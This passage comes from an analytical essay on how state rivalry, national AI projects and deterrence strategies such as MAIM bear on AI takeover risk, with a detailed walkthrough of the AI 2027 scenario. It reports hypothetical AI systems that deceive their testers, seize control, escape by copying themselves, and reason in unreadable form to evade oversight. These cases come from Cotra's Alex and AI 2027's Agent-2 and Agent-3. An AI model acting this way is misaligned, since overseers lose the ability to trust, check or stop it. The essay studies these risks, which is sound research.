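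The table doesn't show how much geopolitics contributes to these catastrophes, because the survey sorted them by their immediate cause, and rivalry between states could have come before any of them. The survey counted a catastrophe as war only if humans brought it about deliberately, for example by using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. If fear of China led an American company to deploy an untrusted model, which then took over, that would count as a takeover, and the survey wouldn't record the race. If AI systems seized power in the confusion of a war between two states, that would also count as a takeover, because it falls under part 2 of *What failure looks like*. "Automated War" doesn't fit any of the named scenarios well, because AI systems do the fighting and humans can't stop it.

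The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of a fast takeover by a single system since they entered the field. Carlier and colleagues warn that some may have done so only because they had come to expect another disaster first. If researchers were shifting from fast scenarios to slow ones, they were shifting toward scenarios in which competitive pressure plays a much larger role.

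### Carlsmith on the decision to deploy

Carlsmith asks why anybody would deploy a system that will later seek power, a question raised by slow takeover scenarios. His report argues in six steps, from the possibility of building capable AI systems that make their own plans to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He originally put the chance of all six happening by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

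In his account, decision-makers choose whether to deploy the system based on what they believe about it and what they stand to gain or lose. They may not know that it is misaligned, particularly if it has been deceiving its testers. The possible gains include profit, prestige, cures for diseases, power for their company or country, keeping up with a competitor, and preventing someone else from deploying first. Without any rivals, they would have less reason to deploy, but many of these incentives would remain.

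Competition can also escalate, because each developer that accepts more risk gives the others a reason to accept even more. Carlsmith adds that a developer might release a system that fails the developer's own safety standards because it expects a competitor's system to be worse. If cautious developers refuse to cut corners, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

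He doubts, though, that "abstract, game-theoretical models" like these can predict social and political reality. Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep minimum standards fairly high.

This is a good objection to a simple story about companies, but it is much less reassuring about states, because no regulator or court has authority over both the United States and China. Carlsmith lists rival nations "gaining in power", along with pandemics and dying grandparents, among the things that could make concerns about AI takeover seem remote, but he doesn't treat competition between states as a separate problem. His decision-makers may work for a laboratory, a company or a government, and for simplicity he treats them as if they all agreed. This leaves out cases where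 a government and a company disagree about whether to deploy.

### Cotra's fixed assumption

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) includes racing among the premises of its takeover scenario. A company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks and rewards it when human judges approve of the results. Alex comes to understand its own training very well and learns that it can earn the most reward by always looking safe and by deceiving the judges when that helps. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. The copies change the world so quickly that people can no longer follow what they are doing, and Alex then does better by seizing control than by continuing to please people.

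Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions. The training method must keep working as models grow. The company must make only basic and obvious efforts to prevent a takeover, though it may work hard on everyday safety. And AI companies must be "racing forward", meaning they keep training the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.

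She doesn't claim that companies will in fact race forward. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of takeover tend to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to find out what would happen if nobody took special precautions. That is a sensible way to study misalignment, but it means that the story can't show what racing contributes. If *R* stands for racing forward and *T* for takeover, then

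P(*T*) = P(*R*) × P(*T* given *R*) + P(not *R*) × P(*T* given not *R*).

Cotra argues that, given her other two assumptions, the probability of a takeover with racing is above 50%. The effect of racing depends on how much lower that probability would be without a race. If it were 5%, racing would make a takeover more than ten times as likely. If it were also above 50%, stopping the race might achieve very little. She left that comparison to later work.

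Cotra's "racing forward" assumption doesn't quite describe a race. It specifies how far Magma goes but not why, and Magma has no named rival, so an ambitious company with no competitors would also satisfy it. States come in only when Cotra explains why she is less hopeful than some of her colleagues that laboratories will pause near the dangerous zone. She expects that somebody, "perhaps an authoritarian government", will try to build systems in that zone, and that everyone else will feel at least some pressure to get there first. This is a reason to think the assumption realistic, but it doesn't affect how the story unfolds.

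### Why states stayed in the background

Some of the reasons are on record. Cotra deliberately set the question aside. The 2021 framework was meant to distinguish seven existing scenarios, and three variables were enough. It also describes the decisions of governments and companies as very hard to predict, and explicitly makes no attempt to predict them.

Critch had a more principled reason. He was looking for processes that reach the same end whoever carries out the steps, and he compared them to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. On this view, it hardly matters which company or country is in front, and intervening against one of them may be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. The view works well for a market with thousands of firms, but when there are only two serious contenders,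 it matters a lot who they are, because a single agreement between them could end the race.

Other explanations are guesses. Researchers who studied misalignment may have felt they knew too little about foreign policy. Some may have worried that writing about a race with China would help to start one, though none of these works gives this reason. Ignorance of race dynamics is not a good explanation, since formal race models had existed since 2013 and Critch cites one.

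Timing may also have mattered. After the United States imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it became harder to imagine powerful AI arriving without governments fighting over it. A forum post from around that time, *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, responds to a story in which hundreds of millions of AI systems, supposedly busy with research, turn on their employers. It objects that the story leaves out the years before 2036, when countries would compete viciously for computing power, raw materials and territory, and some might regard a world with a single AI power as a threat to their existence.

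## Arguments over a state-run AI project, 2023 to early 2025

In 2023, most people who wanted governments to act on the risks of advanced AI wanted them to restrain the companies developing it. The US Senate held hearings, world leaders met at summits, and AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went much further in an article for *TIME*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes his proposal for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, in which member countries would be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that broke the moratorium.

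By the end of 2024, a commission that advises Congress wanted the government to fund a race to build such AI. In most of the earlier takeover stories, company managers decided, for example, whether to keep using an untrusted model. If a government runs the leading project, officials make those decisions. People disagreed about whether officials would make them any better.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

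Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in technology, but he thinks this project is coming whether people like it or not.

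He expects AI to keep improving in large jumps until AI agents start to widely automate software engineering and other office work. Meanwhile, he expects something to frighten officials in Washington, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading AI companies. Officials will then conclude that AI will be a decisive military technology and refuse to leave it to a startup.

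Aschenbrenner compares this to early 2020, when most officials dismissed COVID-19 until, within weeks, the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. The comparison supports only part of his forecast. It shows that governments can act quickly and spend enormous sums once a threat is obvious. But the US government got its COVID-19 vaccines by paying competing companies, not by merging them.

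The project he has in mind could be a joint venture with the government in which AI companies "voluntarily" merge their efforts, without literal nationalization. The government would treat the companies much as the Pentagon treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In practice this is close to a forced merger, even if private shareholders still own the companies.

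He also argues that the alternatives are worse. A private company probably can't keep out Chinese intelligence without extensive help from American intelligence agencies. He wants superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, to be under a legal chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, because a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. And he doubts that competing companies would slow down for safety unless somebody coordinated them.

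### A lead that buys time

In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explains why he wants the United States and its allies to be well ahead of China. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. In a fast intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly develop more capable successors, a lead of a few months might be enough.

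He thinks China could catch up by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing American algorithms. It could also steal the weights of a model able to do AI research and use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

The size of the lead matters for alignment because the leading project can use that time to slow down and work on it. A six-month delay would use up only a quarter of a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner expects that a project with only a two-month lead would keep racing rather than slow down.

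*IIIc. Superalignment* describes how the project would use the time. Researchers would first align systems somewhat more capable than people. They might use AI assistants to help human judges find faults, study whether honesty on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and develop something like a lie detector that works on a model's internal activity. If they came to trust these systems, they would set millions of copies to work on aligning much more capable ones. Meanwhile, the project could delay its next training run or shift a large share of its computing power to alignment research.

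Aschenbrenner himself acknowledges the weakness in this plan, which is that the AI systems doing the alignment research might not be honest about their results. A longer lead gives people more time to check those results, but they would still need a way to do so.

A leader might also not use its lead to be more careful. In the 2013 race model, if a national project doubled the American lead but the campaign for it also doubled enmity, the project would take no more precautions than before. Telling Americans that "the free world's very survival" depends on winning creates a real risk of increasing enmity.

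Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once the US is clearly going to win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI. A country that expects to lose for good has a strong reason to attack the winner's data centres before that happens, and Aschenbrenner hopes the deal would prevent such an attack. For that to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe the promises of a rival that would soon be strong enough to break them.

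People can want a lead in AI without supporting a state-run project. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028 to argue that democracies must lead in AI, but it credits the existing lead to private companies and mainly wants governments to stop making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and it wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority.

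The commission mostly proposed long-term contracts and funding for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The state would be a very large customer of these companies, not their owner, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a secret government laboratory.

The recommendation also omits the part of Aschenbrenner's argument most relevant to AI takeover, which is that a lead would let someone decide to delay. The commission instead proposed ways to go faster. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that the Trump administration and Congress intended little regulation of AI, although both parties were keen to outcompete China. A project set up on those terms would have money and urgency, but no obvious reason to use its lead for safety.

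### Control without a merger

The research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would probably never need a single state-run project. Several of the companies behind the leading AI laboratories were worth more than a trillion dollars each, and the laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business. Taking over the laboratories would meet huge legal and political resistance, and policymakers would worry about ending the competition among companies that had put the United States ahead.

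The group instead expects officials to tighten control gradually and lists thirteen sets of powers they might use. Some are directly relevant to misalignment. The government could station permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear power plants, require approval before large training runs, or insist that a federal agency be able to switch a model off.

Whether these powers would make a takeover less likely depends on what officials use them for. In the group's three illustrative scenarios, the government responds to American researchers leaving for China and Saudi Arabia, to a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and to AI that makes it easy to design biological weapons. None of the scenarios involves a misaligned model. In the autonomous weapons scenario, officials join company boards to make sure the companies' work speeds up defence projects, which would probably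 increase the risk of a takeover.

*Soft Nationalization* also predicts that the United States won't slow the overall pace of AI development without an international agreement that includes China. If that is right, American officials might not stop an untrusted model even if they had all the legal powers they needed to do so.

One commenter objected that the legal and economic obstacles would matter much less if the government became seriously worried about superintelligence. That seems right, since governments have done very expensive and disruptive things in emergencies. The group replied that officials might get the control they wanted without the trouble of owning AI companies. Aschenbrenner had said something similar about defence contracts, so the two sides agree more than the word "nationalization" suggests. They disagree mainly about whether several separate projects would remain.

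### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for AI dominance would probably provoke an attack. They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to giving its owner control of the world. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would try to stop it.

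A state has reason to intervene in a rival's AI development because it can't rely on the rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it, and because it would also suffer if the rival lost control of its AI. It also has the means to intervene, since the largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground and their chips come from fragile supply chains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage might emerge by default, and describes measures ranging from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres.

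Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter, above all, what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A misaligned system would also have its best chance to shape its successors during such a recursion. If the threats worked, they would slow both sides at this particularly dangerous point without either having to trust the other to slow down voluntarily.

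Critics raised several objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, tried to answer.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that carries on with its project loses it only if the sabotage succeeds, so carrying on looks better than giving the project up, unless an attack would also harm the state in some other way. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats could still push a determined state towards less risky methods, force it to spend money on defences and reveal its intentions. These effects would be useful but fall well short of preventing superintelligence.

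Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have progressed, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking at a certain point depends on visibility more than most policies do. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to add inspections and other verification, which would make MAIM more like the arms-control agreements that Aschenbrenner considers unrealistic.

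The dispute about speed is harder to settle. David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja said that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if the recursion turned out to be faster.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM compares unfavourably with nuclear deterrence because retaliation would be less reliable and states might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer this well by pointing out that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than punishing someone afterwards, so anonymous sabotage could still work.

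This strategy conflicts most sharply with Aschenbrenner's on security. He wants to protect data centres against sabotage and outright attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only deterrent left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state can try to prevent the theft of its models while leaving its data centres open to attack, but many defences against theft also keep out saboteurs.

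RAND researchers have suggested less aggressive approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favours resilience. They think states are racing because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If countries thought they could survive coming second, they would have less reason to deploy an untrusted model to come first.

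### How state control could reduce the risk of AI takeover

The most direct benefit of a single national project is the absence of domestic competitors. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this benefit but doubts that it is very large. Teams inside a project can race one another, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to examine their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Most of the race models support the idea that fewer competitors means less danger. The size of the benefit depends on how well the government would otherwise regulate the companies, which is unknown.

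Better security could help in two ways. If China can't steal a model, the United States keeps more of its lead and has less reason to rush. Aschenbrenner also wants to run dangerous models on computers cut off from the internet, with other AI systems watching them, which would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere.

The need for better security is clearer than the need for a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how such a project could function, judges that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. According to Forethought, a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but might attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could also get much of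 the same benefit without a merger by providing or requiring strong security at several companies.

Forethought is similarly unsure whether centralizing American AI development would buy time. Pooling the country's computing power might speed up American progress, increase the lead and leave room for a later pause. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project down, and China might respond by centralizing too. A government that had justified its project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who want a three-month delay because their safety measurements are ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the model. A company manager would face the same dilemma, and Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that the officials would handle it competently.

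### How it could increase the risk

The most serious argument against a national project is that it could intensify the race with China. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal American models. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivalry could make governments accept a risk of losing control that they would otherwise reject. Both claims are plausible, but they rest mostly on strategic reasoning and historical analogy. How much a project would intensify the race depends largely on what China would do without one. Aschenbrenner expects private AI progress alone to alarm the Chinese government, in which case a project would add less to the race than its critics fear.

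A project that included rival governments might avoid this problem. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea, and one Forethought note tentatively judges it feasible and desirable. A single project would still hold enormous power.

Secrecy could make misalignment harder to notice. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure facilities and have less freedom to leave. Forethought points out that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. Its main concern is wrongdoing by people, but the same outsiders might also notice that a model was deceiving its testers. Aschenbrenner relies on courts, Congress and the military's refusal to follow illegal orders, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. These checks limit what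 people may lawfully do, but they would do little to reveal whether a model was misaligned. Independent inspectors with technical training would be more useful, and the government could send them into private companies without creating a state-run project.

A project run for national defence would also tend to put AI into military use sooner. Aschenbrenner expects military systems to depend on AI within a few years, because any country that held back would be at its enemies' mercy. He proposes keeping superintelligence in an isolated laboratory, where it would invent weapons, and deploying only simpler systems that people had more reason to trust. That would be safer than putting superintelligence in charge of an army, if people could tell whether the inventions contained hidden flaws. As the 2021 framework implies, AI systems need less capability to take over if people have already given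 them control of weapons. Private companies also sell AI to armies, but state ownership would remove their option to refuse.

Forethought argues that a single project would make it easier for people to plant secret loyalties in its AI systems, because fewer independent experts could detect them, and would leave fewer other centres of power to resist. The argument could extend to misaligned AI, since a system that captured the only advanced project would face no outside AI of similar ability.

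On the other hand, having several projects creates more chances to build a misaligned AI. If each of three projects had an independent 10% chance of building one capable of takeover, the chance that at least one would do so is about 27%. The chances wouldn't be independent, because the projects would use similar methods. The other projects' AI systems might help stop the dangerous one, but they might also share its goals or bargain with it. This is one of the least settled parts of the debate.

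### Takeover by AI or by people

Aschenbrenner and Forethought both worry about people using AI to seize power, which is a different risk from AI takeover. Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive could overthrow the government without needing the company's staff, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He sees the state's long-established checks and balances as the solution. Forethought fears a small group that controls both the government and the only advanced AI project, and doubts that those checks would survive. State control would therefore reduce the risk of a coup by a chief executive but make one easier for those who control the government.

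Successful alignment could make such a coup easier. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but a perfectly obedient AI army would follow whoever was entitled to command it. Aschenbrenner makes this point about dictators, but it applies to any government with such an army. If a national project gained enough time to make its AI reliably obedient, it would reduce the risk of AI takeover but remove one of the main protections against human tyranny.

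Whether a national AI project would do more good than harm depends on how likely misalignment is. Suppose the project would reduce the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of AI takeover were 10% without the project, the project would lower it by two points, less than the three it would add to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk were 40%, the project would lower it by eight points. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good. Someone much more worried about misalignment could accept most of Forethought's analysis and still want the project, but only if it would reduce the risk of AI takeover, and Forethought doubts it would do so by much.

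Some forms of state control might let officials stop a dangerous training run without putting the country's only advanced AI under their command. Forethought suggests letting several companies continue but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Another option is a national project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares models close to its best with competing companies.

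## How the US–China contest builds up in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI might become far more capable than people by the end of 2027, then splits into two endings. Its events include the theft of model weights, sabotage and a president considering whether to nationalize an AI company. Up to August 2027, no AI system tries to seize power, and most of the tension comes from the US and Chinese governments growing more afraid of each other as the technology improves.

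### The authors and their method

Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and also wrote the soft takeoff scenario of 2019. In another scenario, from August 2021, he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme, and Larsen had done safety research at MIRI and founded a policy group. Dean, a Harvard student, worked on the figures for computing power, which he explains in *Compute Forecast* (2025). Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

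The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts.

In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as how far the government would get involved, and then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. It also avoided choosing the most likely event every month, because the story would then be too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, but the chance of at least one over two and a half years is about 60%. So the general growth of state involvement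 in *AI 2027* is a forecast, while a specific event such as the theft in February 2027 is more of an illustration.

The story follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain leads the world in AI, and its American competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company.

### China centralizes first

OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. The table shows the speed of its algorithmic research (the search for better ways to train and run models) as a multiple of the speed people would reach without AI.

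| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Speed of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25 |

AI improves slightly more slowly than these numbers suggest. About half of ordinary progress comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way, so speeding up research tenfold makes overall progress only about five times faster.

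In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. American export controls have left it with smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The 12% share is realistic, since a later forecast focused mainly on Europe, also titled *Compute Forecast*, describes a Chinese share of 11% as plausible and cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 11.5%.

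China's leader distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. He begins to nationalize AI research. He makes companies share information immediately and, over the next year, merges their best researchers into a group led by DeepCent, with a huge new data centre at a nuclear power station. Some party members also discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

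In late 2026, the US government is still only a customer of OpenBrain. The Pentagon starts to buy much more from the company, including help with cyber operations and data analysis, but Pentagon bureaucracy slows this down.

Forethought's best guess was that a centralized American project would prompt China to speed up. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes before the United States has a centralized project, because private American companies are already pulling ahead. This is closer to what Aschenbrenner expected. If it is right, an American president couldn't prevent a Chinese national project just by declining to start an American one.

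### The theft of Agent-2

Centralization doesn't give China better algorithms, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft. Taking Agent-1 immediately would mean missing out on better models, but if they wait, they may never get in.

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. Nobody knows whether it would do so. OpenBrain decides not to release the model yet. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials know everything the model can do, but Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years know too.

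In February, OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute. Its motive is largely self-interest, since the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. Lifland told Filan that OpenBrain doesn't want officials to discover later that it had hidden something so powerful.

The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expected people to fear AI for hacking before they feared it for biological weapons. Anthropic's caution over Mythos suggests this was a good guess.

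An aide gives the President a list of options that runs from doing nothing new to full nationalization. His advisers from the technology industry tell him that nationalization would destroy what makes the company valuable, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon. This mild form of soft nationalization comes too late to stop China from stealing the weights of Agent-2. Russia also tries to steal them but fails.

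The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little damage. By now China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into the new data centre zone and cut the zone off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

### Less time to check each model

The theft matters for alignment mainly because it shrinks OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 but two months behind by August 2027. A one-month pause to test a suspect model would then use up half of OpenBrain's lead, compared with a sixth a year earlier. Without the theft, the lead might have grown, because China would have had weaker models to help with its research. The officials who join OpenBrain after the theft don't restore the lead. Their first priority is to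 prevent another theft, and they aren't there to look for misalignment.

As research is automated, OpenBrain gives up more progress for each month it spends checking its models, and the checking gets harder. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to produce Agent-3, which is better at coding than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help them supervise Agent-3, although Agent-2 is less capable. Agent-3 also reasons partly in a form that people can't read.

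After months of testing, the safety team can't tell whether training has made Agent-3 more honest or just better at lying. Agent-3 is therefore untrusted, but OpenBrain keeps using it, and by June it is advising managers on matters including how to handle the government. OpenBrain also trains its models almost continuously. If it updates a model every day, as it does with Agent-2, the model changes about thirty times during a month-long test.

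OpenBrain loses some of the people most likely to notice a misaligned model because of a rule meant to keep secrets from China. In May, its Pentagon contract gives everyone who works on its models two months to get a security clearance. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some AI safety sympathizers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. One spy still has access and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

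Outside testing also starts late. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute doesn't hear about Agent-3 while the model is doing research for OpenBrain. In July, about four months after Agent-3 started work inside the company, OpenBrain releases a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. External testers get Agent-3-mini a week before its release, and their preliminary results suggest that it could help amateurs design biological weapons.

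The takeaways that accompany *AI 2027* include the prediction that an international race "will lead to cutting corners on safety". In the story up to August, the theft depends on a foreign rival, and the clearances probably do too, but a purely commercial race could have produced much of the same haste. OpenBrain automated its research partly to beat other American companies, and it kept Agent-2 private partly to concentrate on research.

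### August 2027

By August, the White House has realized that AI systems are doing most of the research. Defence officials worry that a six-month lead might let one country's hackers leave the other blind and defenceless.

OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, and all American companies together have 70%. China has 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster. DeepCent is therefore working at the speed OpenBrain reached in June, which is consistent with being two months behind. If OpenBrain's speedup rose steadily from 10 to 25 over those two months, it did roughly three years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in that time. China has fewer chips, so it can't easily close the gap, and its stolen copy of Agent-2 is now out of date.

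The President has his own doubts about whether the AI systems are on America's side, but OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. He and his advisers think they must keep going or lose catastrophically to China, so they tighten chip export controls, further restrict OpenBrain's internet connections and wiretap its employees, which catches the last Chinese spy. The government now watches the company very closely but still doesn't help manage it. It also won't help OpenBrain's competitors slow it down. When the trailing American companies pushed for regulations to do that in July, they failed because OpenBrain had the President's support.

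Officials also make plans in case China threatens the American lead. Under one plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world computing power from 20% to 50%. This would be a large step towards a single national project. The plan is legally doubtful as written because the Act no longer covers outright seizure, but a president might get a similar result by rationing computing power or making companies prioritise OpenBrain's work.

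The Pentagon also draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres. In *AI 2027*, the threat of sabotage does not deter either side from automating AI research, although Hendrycks and colleagues hoped it would. China's defences against hackers make missile strikes the obvious next step, much as *Against racing to AGI* warned.

A much smaller group plans for an AI system that goes rogue. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would escape and ally with a foreign enemy, so they see even this danger partly as a foreign policy problem. Officials and OpenBrain agree to install an emergency shutdown system in data centres. This would be useful if somebody detected an escape, but less useful against a model that stayed where it was and behaved well during tests.

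American diplomats consider an arms-control treaty under which both countries could halt research if someone found evidence of a rogue AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, and negotiators could start from nuclear treaties. China has more reason to want a deal because it is losing. It approaches American diplomats, but the talks produce no agreement. Washington is ahead and would rather extend its lead, whereas Aschenbrenner had proposed that the United States offer China a deal once an American win was clear. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan.

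### Where the dates stand now

When *AI 2027* came out, its team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, up from 2027 when the project began, and Lifland's was 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing them would have been annoying.

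Both men then moved their medians later. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% as of July.

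Their forecasts were getting shorter again by then. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. (This figure covers overall progress, so it isn't directly comparable with the research speeds in the table.)

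They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose for research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. OpenBrain reaches that point in August 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues tried simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Even so, nobody can now dismiss the scenario's dates as obviously too early.

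The November update says much less about the contest between states, but it returns to the theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights. A stolen recipe would be less immediately useful than stolen weights, because China would still need enough chips to train the model.

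## The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

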